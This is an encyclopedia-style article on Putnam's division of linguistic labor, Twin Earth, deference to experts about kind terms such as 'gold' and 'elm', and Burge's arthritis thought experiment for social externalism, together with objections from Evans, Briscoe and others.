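# Division of Linguistic Labor and Deference to Experts about Kinds

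## Words, kinds and extensions

The division of linguistic labor is an arrangement in which only some of the people who use a word can tell what it applies to, and the others rely on them when they use it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam named the arrangement in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Philosophers of language and mind have since argued about how far it reaches, and in particular about whether a person can mean something definite by a word when it is mostly other people who know what it covers.

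Someone who buys a gold ring can ask for gold and tell her friends that the ring is gold without having any means of checking. Touch, taste and sight will not settle the matter, according to *A Field Guide to Hallmarking* from the Goldsmiths' Company, the London guild whose hall housed Britain's first assay office. An assay office is a laboratory that tests precious metals. Its staff used to scrape a small sample off the ring, but now they mostly use X-ray fluorescence, which needs no sample. They stamp or laser the result into the metal as a hallmark. British law requires the test and the mark before anyone can sell a gold item that weighs more than one gram.

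Suppose the ring turns out to be gilded brass. The buyer will say that the shop cheated her, not that her word "gold" covered gilded brass all along, even though she could not have told the two apart. She meant gold, but she knows too little about the metal for her own knowledge to explain how her word referred to it.

### Extension, intension and stereotype

The extension of a word is the set of things the word is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Putnam warned that this definition simplifies in two ways. "Rabbit" can also mean a coward, so a word has an extension only in a particular sense. And "tree" has many borderline cases, but a set either contains a thing or does not. Putnam accepted both simplifications for the sake of argument, as does most of the later literature.

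Two expressions can share an extension and still differ in meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney has a heart, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, but they are not synonyms. Philosophers traditionally say that the two expressions differ in intension, which is roughly the concept or condition that goes with an expression. Putnam complained that philosophers had made extension fairly precise but had left intension as vague as the word "concept".

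Concepts are what people think with, while words belong to particular languages. English "gold" and French "or" are two words for one concept, while the word "rabbit" expresses two concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also distinguishes concepts that represent kinds from the kinds themselves, so the metal gold is distinct from both the concept of gold and the word that expresses it. In 1975, Putnam used "concept" for something in the individual speaker's head. Later writers often use it for something a person can possess while being partly wrong about what it covers, and much of the dispute is about whether they are entitled to use it that way.

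"Gold", "elm" and "arthritis" are kind terms, general words for a sort of thing whose members, people think, share something that explains their common features. "Hunter" is not such a term, because a hunter is anyone who hunts and there is nothing further to discover about what makes someone a hunter. People expect gold to have an underlying nature that explains its color, its weight and the way it melts, but such expectations can be wrong. Putnam observed that tuberculosis turned out to have a common cause, while some other diseases turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. He held that where no hidden structure exists, the surface features determine what belongs to the kind. He also suspected that most nouns, even "pencil", behave like kind terms to some degree. If microscopes revealed that pencils had always been living organisms, people might well say that pencils had turned out to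 be organisms, and they could hardly say this if "pencil" simply meant an artifact for writing.

The buyer does know roughly the stereotype of gold, Putnam's name for the typical features a speaker must associate with a word to count as knowing it. The stereotype of gold includes being yellow, and the stereotype of a tiger includes having stripes. Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired the word. How much a speaker has to know varies from word to word. English speakers must know what tigers look like, but for "elm" it is enough to know that elms are common deciduous trees, and for "molybdenum" it may be enough to know that it is a metal. These standards belong to a community and could have been different. Putnam imagined a tribe in which people must be able to recognize an elm to count as knowing the word for it.

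A stereotype does not have to be true of every member of the kind, since albino tigers are still tigers. It also does not have to pick out the kind's extension. The stereotype of an elm, "common deciduous tree", fits many trees that are not elms. In *Some Remarks on Putnam's Contributions to Semantics*, the philosopher Tyler Burge (2013) credits Putnam with seeing that a speaker can be competent with a natural kind word while having little ability to explain it.

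### Two assumptions about meaning

Putnam's target was a pair of assumptions that, in his view, nearly all earlier theories of meaning shared:

- Knowing the meaning of a word is "just a matter of being in a certain psychological state". Memories and dispositions count here as well as conscious states.
- Meaning determines extension. If two words have the same intension, they have the same extension.

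The heart and kidney example shows that one extension can go with two intensions. Philosophers thought it obvious that one intension could not go with two extensions, and Putnam noted that none of them had argued for this. He guessed that they had inherited the idea from ancient and medieval writers, who thought of a concept as a list of conditions that together settle exactly what falls under it.

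Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap, two of the founders of modern philosophy of language, treated meanings as abstract objects that many people can grasp, rather than as things in the mind. Putnam thought this changed less than it seemed to, because each person still grasped a meaning alone, and their mental state still determined which meaning it was.

In Putnam's argument, a psychological state is narrow if it does not require the existence of any individual other than the person who is in it. Pain is narrow in this sense, but jealousy, as people ordinarily talk about it, is not, because Anna can be jealous of Ben only if Ben exists. Putnam called the doctrine that all genuine psychological states are narrow "methodological solipsism". He found it explicit in Descartes and implicit in most later philosophy of mind, and he thought it a poor program for psychology. He still read the assumption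 about knowing meanings in this narrow way, because he took that to be what its defenders meant.

On that reading, the two assumptions are that a speaker's narrow psychological state fixes the intension she attaches to a word, and that the intension fixes the extension. Together they imply that any two speakers in the same narrow state use the word for the same things. Even one pair of speakers who match in narrow state but use the word for different things would show that the two assumptions cannot both be true.

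### Twin Earth

Putnam used a science-fiction example to argue that two speakers can be in the same narrow psychological state while their words have different extensions. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like Earth in almost every respect and even has inhabitants who speak English. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. In 1750, chemists on neither planet could have distinguished H₂O from XYZ. Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth at the time, and his counterpart on Twin Earth had the same beliefs, feelings and interior monologue about what each of them called "water". But Putnam argued that Oscar's word was already true of H₂O and not of XYZ, while his counterpart's was true of XYZ and not of H₂O.

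The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out that a human body is about 60 percent water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact physical copy of anybody here. This is a minor problem for the thought experiment, because Putnam said that his stories did not depend on exact duplicates, and a similar story works for substances that human bodies do not contain.

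Putnam could not keep both the idea that a speaker's psychological state determines what she means and the principle that meaning determines extension. He gave up the first and kept the second, though more or less by stipulation. He proposed to describe a word's meaning by listing its grammatical category, a broad category such as "liquid", its stereotype, and its extension. One could instead leave the extension off the list, as he understood David Lewis to do. The drawback is that "elm" and "beech" then have the same meaning for someone who cannot tell the trees apart, even though the words are true of different trees.

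### Same liquid, same metal, same disease

The case depends on the claim that "water" excluded XYZ before anyone could have known it. Putnam defended this claim by looking at how people teach kind terms. Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is water" assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what she and others in her community have called "water". She takes the lesson back if the glass turns out to hold gin. If her assumption is correct, then for anything else to be water is for it to be the same liquid as what is in the glass. Each kind term has its own version of this sameness relation, such as same liquid for "water", same metal for "gold" and same disease for "arthritis". The standard samples are the things to which other members of the kind must bear this relation.

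Putnam also stated the rule for possible situations as well as the actual one. For every possible situation W, and everything x in W:

x is water if and only if x bears the sameness relation to the sample in the actual world.

The closing phrase matters because if the rule were based on the sample in W instead, XYZ would be water in a situation where the lakes held XYZ. Under Putnam's rule, people in that situation drink something other than water and use the sound "water" for it.

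Finding out whether two liquids are the same can take any amount of research, and later research can overturn the answer. An English speaker in 1750 might have called XYZ "water", and he would have been wrong about the liquid. Speakers a century later would have avoided the mistake, though the word's extension had not changed. A word can therefore have its extension before anyone can tell exactly what belongs to it.

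It is less clear what makes two samples the same. Putnam held that they must both be liquids and agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Usually the important property is composition. But "water" sometimes means the chemically pure substance and sometimes the stuff in Lake Michigan, and someone who used XYZ for drinking and washing might reasonably call it water. The word "gold" is loose in the same way. An assay office will hallmark a nine-carat ring as gold, although only nine parts in twenty-four are gold, but a chemist who had asked for a sample of the element would reject it.

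Putnam differed here from Saul Kripke, who had independently reached a similar account of kind terms. According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, both believed in natural kinds, but only Kripke took them to be divisions in nature that hold regardless of people's interests. If interests help to fix the sameness relation, Putnam's definition does not specify whose interests count.

Critics have questioned the step from samples to chemistry. Eddy Zemach, whose objection appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, doubted that pointing at the local liquid in 1750 could have singled out H₂O, and thought that Putnam had merely stipulated that it did. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might be a kind of water. Putnam himself accepted something close to this in a different case, saying that if both liquids had been plentiful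 on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. Zemach's doubt is harder to answer, because the sameness relation has to depend on something that people at the time couldn't test. His objection is much weaker for the gold ring, since assayers near the shop can test the metal now.

Philosophers have not settled the wider question, which concerns thoughts as well as words. Externalists hold that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings, and internalists deny this. In a 2009 poll cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 51.1 percent of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism and 20 percent endorsed internalism. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, about 26 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism.

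### The environment and the community

Traditional theories of meaning, Putnam wrote, leave out "the contribution of society and the contribution of the real world". Twin Earth in 1750 isolates the world's contribution. Neither planet has an expert who could tell the liquids apart, so expertise cannot explain why the extensions differ. The only relevant difference is the liquid in the lakes. Other cases isolate society's contribution, including Putnam's admitted inability to tell an elm from a beech and Burge's story of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* attributes the difference between the twins to the natural environment and the difference in Burge's story to linguistic practice.

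The influences of the community and the world are harder to separate outside thought experiments. The samples that fix the extension of "water" are whatever most speakers in a community have called "water", so the community helps select the samples even where the world determines what they have in common. With gold, the community also includes people who can test whether something is gold.

The division of linguistic labor concerns the community's contribution to fixing a word's extension, and it leaves several questions open. The buyer relies on assayers to tell her whether her ring is gold. She may also let them decide what "gold" means, but finding out whether she does requires evidence about ordinary speakers. Jewelers and chemists may disagree about where to draw the line, and then someone has to decide which of them count as the relevant experts. Experts have also been wrong about kinds,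 sometimes for centuries. A further difficulty would arise if an AI system learned its concepts of gold and arthritis from human language and came to know more about metals and diseases than any assayer or doctor. The people it learned those concepts from would no longer be the best judges of what falls under them.

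## Putnam's division of linguistic labor

In Putnam's Twin Earth story, nobody on either planet in 1750 could have told water from XYZ. He followed it with cases in which some people can tell two things apart and others cannot, and he based the division of linguistic labor on these cases.

### Aluminum and molybdenum, elms and beeches

Putnam supposed that only an expert can tell molybdenum pots and pans from aluminum ones. Although he had acquired the word "molybdenum", he did not know whether this was true, or even whether anyone could make a pan out of the metal.

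In this version of Twin Earth, molybdenum is as common as aluminum is on Earth, and aluminum is as rare as molybdenum is here. Pans there are made of molybdenum. The names are also switched, so people on Twin Earth call molybdenum "aluminum" and aluminum "molybdenum". Visitors from Earth would probably suspect nothing, especially since the locals would call the pans "aluminum", but a metallurgist from either planet could easily identify the metal. A speaker on Earth who knows no metallurgy and his counterpart on Twin Earth may be in the same psychological state when they talk about "aluminum" pans, but Putnam held that the word is true of aluminum when the first man uses it and of molybdenum when the second does.

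Putnam's elm case starts with an ordinary situation. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and he said that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Yet his word "elm" was true of elms, just as a botanist's is, and his word "beech" was true of beeches. If he had pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong about the tree.

One might object that Putnam's psychological state did differ between the two words, since he knew that one sort of tree is called "elm" and the other "beech". Putnam answered any objection of this kind by imagining a Twin Earth where the two words are swapped and where he has an exact duplicate. The duplicate thinks the same thoughts in the same words, but by "elm" he means beech. Putnam thought it absurd to suppose that the duplicate's psychological state differed at all from his own, and he concluded that "'meanings'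 just ain't in the head".

The argument has these steps:

1. When a speaker who cannot tell the trees apart says "elm", his word is true of elms and not of beeches.
2. His duplicate on the planet with the switched names is in the same narrow psychological state when he says "elm".
3. The duplicate's word is true of beeches and not of elms.
4. So a speaker's narrow psychological state does not fix what his word is true of.
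5. The two communities use the word differently. People who can tell the trees apart apply "elm" to elms in one community and to beeches in the other.
6. So the state of the community fixes what each speaker's word is true of.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4. One could deny step 1 by saying that "elm", when used by someone who knows so little, is true of both elms and beeches. But then he would be right whenever he called a beech an elm, and he would not himself claim to have been right once he was told what the tree was. Step 6 is less secure because it does not follow from steps 4 and 5 alone. It is one possible explanation of the difference between the two speakers, and there are others.

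### The gold factory

Putnam asked his readers to think of their community as a factory in which people have different jobs involving gold: some wear gold wedding rings, some sell them, and some tell whether a thing is really gold. Gold matters to all of them, and to people who merely discuss the gold standard, so they all need the word, but it would be a waste of effort for them all to learn how to test for gold. Putnam thought that even sellers could do without the test in a society where few people sell fake gold and anyone in doubt can easily consult an expert. If fraud were common, sellers would have more reason to learn it. Where hallmarking is compulsory, neither sellers nor their customers need to.

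Earlier theories credited each competent speaker with everything associated with a general word, including the conditions a thing must meet to fall under it and some way of recognizing that it meets them. Putnam agreed that all of this exists, but he attributed it to the community as a whole. An assayer's test belongs to the community because other members can benefit from it by asking the assayer. In this way, Putnam wrote, even a very obscure fact can become part of a word's "social meaning" although almost everyone who uses the word does not know it.

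The division of linguistic labor depends on an ordinary division of labor. If only assayers had reason to talk about gold, everyone who had the word would also know how to test for it. A division of linguistic labor requires people who care about gold, and so acquire the word, but whose job is not to test it. The factory comparison does not explain how a community comes to rely on one group of people rather than another, because a language has no managers to assign the jobs.

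### The hypothesis of universality

Putnam conjectured that such a division exists everywhere. He had already put the idea forward in *Meaning and reference* (1973), and in 1975 he named it the "hypothesis of the universality of the division of linguistic labor". According to the hypothesis, every linguistic community has at least some terms that meet two conditions:

- Only a subset of the speakers who acquire the term know its "criteria", the features by which people recognize what it applies to.
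- The other speakers' use of the term "depends upon a structured cooperation between them and the speakers in the relevant subsets".

A single community without any such term would refute the hypothesis. For every word in its language, either everyone who had the word would know its criteria, or the speakers who did not know the criteria would use the word without depending on those who did. A community could have thousands of words that show no division and still fit the hypothesis, as long as a few others show it.

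Putnam suggested investigating whether what he called "extremely primitive peoples" all have a division of linguistic labor. If some did not, that would indicate that it is a product of social evolution. If all did, he thought, one might conjecture that dividing labor, including linguistic labor, is a fundamental trait of the human species. He offered no evidence either way and recommended the subject to sociolinguists.

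The hypothesis would be hard to test as Putnam stated it. To show that a community has no divided terms, a researcher would have to check its entire vocabulary. Putnam also did not specify how much structure the cooperation must have. Children everywhere pick up words before they can apply them reliably, and they ask adults in the meantime. If that is enough, the hypothesis is almost certainly true, but it has little to do with expertise. If only cooperation among competent adults counts, the hypothesis is less certain and more interesting.

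### Chairs, and water before chemistry

Putnam gave "chair" as an example of a word with no division of labor. He did not explain the choice, but presumably anyone who knows the word can recognize a chair about as well as anyone else, and there is no specialist to consult about doubtful cases.

"Water" was in the same position until chemistry developed. People could recognize water for everyday purposes, and nobody had a better way to identify it. Today, Putnam wrote, every speaker must still be able to recognize water under normal conditions, and probably every adult knows that water is H₂O, but only a few could distinguish it from liquids that superficially resemble it. When in doubt, the others would rely on those few. "Water" therefore differs from "elm" in that nearly everybody knows what makes something water, and only the ability to check is confined to specialists. Putnam expected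 more and more words to show this division as science advanced and occupations became more specialized.

Because neither planet has experts in the 1750 story, it does not involve the division of linguistic labor, as Putnam pointed out, or at least not in the way that the elm case does. He added in parentheses that one could read the story as a division of labor across time, but he did not develop the suggestion. On that reading, speakers in 1750 would be relying on chemists who had not yet been born. Since the speakers could not consult these chemists, their reliance could amount only to a readiness to accept later discoveries about the liquid, which Putnam also attributed to Archimedes in the case of gold. This connection is much weaker than the one between a jeweler's customer and an assayer.

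The same story also suggests that experts may do less today than the factory comparison implies. If "water" had the same extension in 1750 and 1950, the arrival of people who could test for water did not change what the word was true of. Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore drew this lesson in *Expressions and their Articulations and Applications* (2019), arguing that a community can introduce a word for something that everyone in it understands poorly, and can use the word successfully even if no one ever understands the thing better.

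Putnam compared the two sorts of word to two sorts of tool. One person can use a hammer or a screwdriver, but it takes a crew to run a steamship. He thought philosophers had treated words too much as though they were all like hammers. "Chair" may well be like a hammer, but "gold" is more like a steamship, because a customer who wants gold and gets it has depended on people whose work she could not have done.

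### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Putnam's discussion moves quickly between three claims:

- The skill of recognizing members of a kind is unevenly spread among the people who use the word for it.
- People who lack the skill rely on people who have it.
- The state of the community fixes the extension of the word for everyone, including people who lack the skill.

Putnam's confession about elms is enough to establish that the skill is unevenly spread, and nobody in the debate denies it.

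How much people rely on experts is less clear. They plainly rely on them for gold, since offices exist to test it. Putnam's elm example does not show any reliance, because he never mentioned asking a botanist about a tree. His word "elm" would have been true of elms even if he had never asked one. Only studies of actual speakers can settle how often people consult experts about ordinary words and whether they accept the answers.

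Putnam's more ambitious claim is about extension, and he stated it without qualification. He wrote that the average speaker who acquires a word of this kind "does not acquire anything that fixes its extension", and that only the state of the linguistic community fixes it. This leaves open whether lay speakers mean by a word whatever the experts mean by it.

The examples establish that the average speaker's narrow psychological state is not enough to determine what a word is true of, but they do not establish that the experts supply what is missing. On the planet with the switched names, botanists apply "elm" to beeches, but so does everyone else who can tell the trees apart. Most of the trees that anyone there has ever called "elms" are beeches, so the standard samples also differ between the two planets. The people from whom the duplicate learned the word were using it for beeches too. Any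 of these differences could explain why his word is true of beeches, and the thought experiment changes all of them at once.

Stojnić and Lepore favor a historical account, on which a speaker's word means whatever it meant for the person she got it from, and so on back to the person who introduced it. She does not have to intend this or remember whom she got the word from. They quote the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed in 1973 that people constantly use general terms they have only the dimmest understanding of. Someone may know nicotine only as the stuff in cigarettes and chlorine only as the stuff in swimming pools. On Stojnić and Lepore's account, such a person depends on other speakers for the extension of her words, but none of those speakers has to be a chemist.

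The relevant authorities really do fix the extension of some words. *Linguistic labor and its division* uses the example of a person whose idea of libel is the same as his idea of slander. His word "libel" still refers to libel, because legal authorities have drawn the distinction for him. A botanist discovers what sets elms apart and can be wrong about it, but a court that rules on the scope of a legal term, within its authority, thereby determines what the term applies to. The paper argues that philosophers have generalized too readily from words for natural kinds, and have therefore overlooked differences in what counts as linguistic labor and who can do it. If that is right, the claim that experts fix extensions is most convincing for legal terms, not for the metals and trees that Putnam used as examples.

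### Evans's objection

Evans interpreted the division of linguistic labor in a way that would make it much less important. Wagner (2020), in *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor*, traces Evans's disagreement with Putnam to a "principle of discrimination", which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. This principle generalizes what Evans called Russell's Principle, after Bertrand Russell. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, explains Russell's Principle as the claim that a person can think about an object only if she knows which object she is thinking about. Evans took this to mean that she must be able to distinguish the object from all other things.

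If a similar requirement holds for kinds, someone who cannot distinguish elms from other trees cannot think about elms. He can still say "elm" and pass on what other people have told him about elms. The community would then help him talk about a kind without helping him think about it, and Putnam's examples would give no reason to believe that the content of a person's thoughts depends on other people. Wagner writes that Evans's reinterpretation eliminates the "antisubjectivist and instrumentalist dimension" of the division of linguistic labor.

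One of Evans's examples illustrates the principle. Putnam described it in his 1983 review of Evans's posthumous book *The Varieties of Reference* for the London Review of Books. A man sees two whirling steel balls on different occasions and cannot tell them apart. He forgets one occasion and remembers the other. It seems to him that he can think about "that ball", but Evans held that he has no such thought. Describing it as whichever ball caused his memory does not help, since the description only indicates how he might find out which ball it was. By the same reasoning, Putnam could use the description "the tree that botanists call an elm" to work out whom to ask about elms, but it would not enable him to think about them.

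Putnam found none of this convincing. He asked what ability a person needs to have an adequate idea of an elm or of water, and why we should believe that anyone could specify that ability without begging the question. Julie Jack, a philosopher at Oxford, replied in a letter to the London Review of Books. She acknowledged that Evans's book did not deal with general terms as such, but she thought he could consistently have tied some of them to abilities to identify things. She also argued that Putnam's division of linguistic labor does not show "that the buck never has to stop", because even if one person relies on another to identify elms, somebody has to be able to do it.

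Putnam conceded something close to this in 1975, when he wrote that people could hardly use words such as "elm" and "aluminum" if nobody had a way of recognizing the things. But it does not follow that everyone who thinks about elms must be able to recognize them, or even, it seems, that someone must be able to in every case. If thinking about water required being able to tell it from XYZ, nobody in 1750 could have thought about water.

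Sainsbury's answer is more direct, although it concerns proper names. Evans agreed that people acquire names easily, often just by hearing others use them, and can then use them to refer. Sainsbury argues that anyone who can refer to a thing in this way can also think about it. Suppose a lecturer tells a class of beginners that David Hume was an eighteenth-century empiricist philosopher. The students who were listening can now use the name, and it would be odd to say that they can refer to Hume but cannot think about him. Sainsbury accepts that a person can say something without understanding it, for example by uttering a foreign sentence on someone else's instructions, but he denies that this happens when people learn a name in the usual way.

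The answer also applies well to kinds. Someone who cannot recognize an elm can read that a disease is killing elms and wonder whether the tree outside her window is an elm. She understands her question and knows how she might get an answer. This is hard to explain unless she is thinking about elms.

### The idiolect objection

Robert Briscoe raises a different objection in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning* (2006). He accepts that a layperson can think about gold and elms but denies that she needs experts to do so. He agrees with Putnam that a word's meaning in someone's idiolect, her own version of a language, can depend on her surroundings. But he argues that the need to consult experts does not show that they fix the word's meaning.

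Briscoe thinks Putnam used "fix" in two senses. Fixing an extension can mean being able to tell what belongs to it, which an assayer can do for gold and a customer cannot. It can also mean making it the case that some things belong and others do not, whether or not anyone can tell which. Suppose the customer intends "gold" to apply to any metal with the same underlying structure as the standard samples, whatever that structure is. Her intention and the samples' actual structure together settle what her word is true of. When she takes a ring to an assayer, she wants to know whether it belongs to an extension that is already settled. Briscoe concludes that people divide the labor of recognizing gold, and that this labor is not linguistic.

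Some of Putnam's own views support Briscoe. If standard samples and a sameness relation determine what is gold, experts can discover what the extension of "gold" includes, but they don't help fix it. In his later book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam denied that expert knowledge accounts for what "water" refers to. Briscoe also quotes Philip Pettit and John McDowell, who held that a word of this kind requires at most that there could be experts.

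Putnam's defenders can reply that the customer has no reliable samples of her own. Her ring may be brass, so she cannot point to it and say that gold is whatever has the same structure. She has to mean the metal that people around her have generally called "gold", so the explanation again depends on the community, though not specifically on its experts. Her difficulty is greater with molybdenum, which she may never have seen, and Putnam himself could not have chosen a sample of elm except by luck.

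Briscoe, following the British philosopher Michael Dummett, answers that a person who cannot tell elms from beeches has only a partial grasp of the two English words, because the trees differ visibly in their leaves, bark and wood, and the difference is easy to learn. Putnam set a lower standard for knowing the word "elm". Gold is different from elms because an ordinary competent speaker cannot reliably tell it from its imitations. If Dummett is right, the elm case shows that a person can use a word he half understands, and gold is the better example of a division of labor among people who understand the word fully.

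This leaves open what "elm" means in the idiolect of someone who half understands it. Briscoe defends the American philosopher John Searle's suggestion that Putnam's personal concept of an elm was that of a tree belonging to the species that the experts he relied on called "elm". Putnam objected that "elm" does not mean this in English. If it did, the German word "Ulme" could not be a synonym, since its meaning has nothing to do with what English speakers call the tree. Briscoe replies that Searle was describing Putnam's concept, not the meaning of the English word.

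That seems a fair reply, and Searle's description also gives the right results for the planet with the switched names. Putnam and his duplicate rely on different experts, so the same description picks out elms for one and beeches for the other, but only because it mentions experts. If Putnam's botanists had used "elm" for beeches, his own word would have been true of beeches too. On Searle's proposal, then, experts help fix the extension of "elm" for people who cannot recognize the tree. Briscoe and Putnam still disagree about whether experts have this role only because the speaker's own understanding of the word gives it to them. Briscoe is careful not to claim that speakers actually have the intentions his account describes, and Putnam did not investigate what ordinary speakers intend.

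## Burge's arthritis case and social externalism

Putnam held that he and his duplicate on the planet with the switched names used "elm" for different trees but had the same thoughts. Burge agreed that they used the word for different trees, but held that their thoughts differed too. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that two people can be alike in every respect that concerns only them and still think different things, because the people around them use a word differently.

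Burge argued against individualism, the view that facts about a person alone determine what that person thinks. His own position, usually called social externalism, is that what a person thinks depends partly on how the surrounding community uses words.

### The thought experiment

Burge imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also believes, falsely, that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, which the patient could have learned from a dictionary. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

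In the second step, the patient lives in a different community but is otherwise the same up to the moment he tells the doctor his fear. He has the same diseases, pains and interior monologue, and he hears and says the same sounds at the same times. In both situations he picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody encouraged him to apply it to his thigh or discouraged him from doing so. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary makers and well-informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so he is using the word as they do when he says that he has arthritis in his thigh.

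The third step is an interpretation of the second. In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word that does. Burge concludes that the patient there does not believe he has arthritis in his thigh, and that he probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all. His beliefs are about a wider class of ailments, which later writers call "tharthritis".

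The argument has these steps:

1. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. He could have had the same physical history, behavior and experiences in a community where people applied "arthritis" to ailments outside the joints as well.
3. In that community, he would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh.
4. So his physical history, behavior and experiences do not fix what he believes.
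5. The relevant difference between the two situations lies in how other people use the word.
6. So what he believes depends partly on how other people use the word, and individualism is false.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4. But steps 1 and 3 are judgments about how to describe the patient, and one could describe him differently without contradicting the story. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that Burge did not present the thought experiment as a deductive proof. Burge thought individualists could resist it only by reinterpreting much of what people ordinarily say about one another's beliefs.

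Step 2 is the easiest to grant. Human bodies contain water, so no one on Twin Earth could be an exact physical copy of someone on Earth. Burge's case avoids this problem because it changes the definition of a word rather than a substance in the patient's body. Other people behave differently in the two communities, but this need not affect the patient before he sees the doctor. Burge adds that the patient could have died as soon as he had spoken.

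### From words to thoughts

Not every difference in a person's surroundings changes what she thinks. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, describes Alfred, who believes of an apple that it is wholesome. If someone had replaced it with an apple that looked the same but was rotten inside, his belief would have been false instead of true. Burge accepts that Alfred's state of mind would have been the same, since he would have thought the same thing about a different apple.

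Burge argued against treating Twin Earth in the same way, as a case where people on the two planets think the same thing about different liquids. Putnam had encouraged this reading by calling "water" indexical, like the word "here", whose extension changes with the place where someone says it. Burge replied that if "water" meant something like "the liquid we find around here", English speakers who visited Twin Earth and called XYZ "water" would be right. By Putnam's own account, they would be wrong, because "water" keeps its extension when its speakers travel.

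Burge also relied on a feature of belief reports. Al may believe that many masts are made of aluminum without believing that they are made of the thirteenth element in the periodic table, which is the same metal. The word "aluminum" in the first report therefore indicates both which metal Al is thinking about and how he thinks about it. Philosophers say that such a word occurs obliquely. A thirsty man on Earth hopes that there is water within twenty miles. His counterpart hopes for the other liquid, and "water" would be the wrong word for describing his hope, even in an oblique position.

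Burge had two reasons for denying that the counterpart has thoughts about water. Nobody on Twin Earth has encountered water or has a word for it, so it is hard to see how the counterpart could have acquired the concept. And if he were thinking about water, many of his everyday beliefs about lakes and taps would be false, even though he formed them as sensibly as the man on Earth did his.

Both reasons support step 3 of the arthritis argument. The patient in the imagined community learned "arthritis" from people who did not mean arthritis by it. If his belief were nevertheless about arthritis, he would be wrong about his thigh even though he used the word just as his doctor did. He may know the words "inflammation" and "joint", and so be able to think about inflammation of the joints. It is therefore doubtful that he could have no thoughts about arthritis at all, but step 3 requires only the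 weaker claim that his belief about his thigh is not about arthritis.

The arthritis case also extends Putnam's conclusion to words that do not name natural kinds. Mohan Matthen's review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes "arthritis" as a purely descriptive term for chronic or recurrent joint pain, whatever its cause. People may expect the diseases it covers to share an underlying nature, as they do with other kind terms, but the doctor in Burge's story corrects the patient by citing a definition. The patient's joints and thigh are the same in both situations, whereas the lakes on Twin Earth contain a different liquid, so the difference in meaning has to come from the community's conventions.

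Burge thought that almost any sort of word would work as well as "arthritis" in his argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he listed artifact terms, color adjectives, words for social roles, abstract nouns and verbs of action, among others. Buckley notes in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions* that on Burge's account, a competent speaker defers to the linguistic community whether or not it contains specialists for the word. Putnam had named "chair" as a word with no division of linguistic labor, but Burge's argument would still apply to someone who misunderstood it.

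### Incomplete understanding

Step 1 depends on a person being able to understand a word incompletely, that is, to use it well enough to think with its concept while being wrong or ignorant about what it covers. Burge called this possibility "the key to the thought experiment". Matthen finds it so familiar now that Burge's long defense of it seems slightly old-fashioned. But in 1979 many philosophers of science were inclined to think that changing a theory changed the meanings of its terms. Some held that Einstein's theory did not contradict Newton's, because the two defined mass differently. By the same reasoning, a patient whose theory of arthritis differed from his doctor's could not disagree with the doctor about arthritis.

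Burge thought that incomplete understanding was common, and ordinary mistakes suggest that he was right. Someone who uses "sofa" for overstuffed armchairs as well as sofas is wrong about what the word covers, but Sawyer thinks it most plausible that she incompletely grasps the concept of a sofa, rather than having a different concept. For most words, many people would differ slightly in how they apply them to unusual cases. If each difference produced a different concept, two people would rarely share one.

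Buckley quotes another of Burge's examples, in which a man named Al thinks that a contract must be based on a formal document. Someone who has made a verbal agreement asks what Al would think of it. Burge says that it would be misleading to reply only that Al would think there was no contract, and that one should add that Al does not believe in verbal contracts. Anyone who adds this uses "contract" in its ordinary sense to describe Al's odd opinion, and so assumes that the opinion is about contracts.

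Burge later explained how this is possible by distinguishing a concept from its explication, the account of a word's meaning that a person would give after some reflection. The patient's explication of "arthritis" would include ailments of the thigh and his doctor's would not, but on Burge's view they share the same concept. A person can also improve her explication, or a community can revise the one in its dictionaries, without changing the concept.

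The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Burge never said how much a person must understand to have a concept at all. Burge's patient has many true beliefs about arthritis and has had the disease for years. Someone who thought that arthritis was a kind of furniture would presumably have no beliefs about the disease, however willing he was to accept correction. There must be many cases between these two, and Burge's argument does not provide a way to decide whether the people in them have the concept. The argument requires only some clear cases of people who understand a word incompletely and still think with its concept.

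### Is the mistake only about a word?

An individualist might say that the patient had a true belief about his ailments and was wrong only in thinking that "arthritis" was the English word for them. He would then have the same belief about his body in both communities, and only the truth of his belief about the word would differ.

The patient's false belief about the word "arthritis" does not show that his only mistake was about the word. He was afraid that a disease he knew from his wrists and ankles had spread to his thigh. When the doctor corrected him, he changed his mind about what he had and wanted to know what was wrong with his leg. If he had been wrong only about English, he could have said he still held the same opinion of his leg and asked for the right word.

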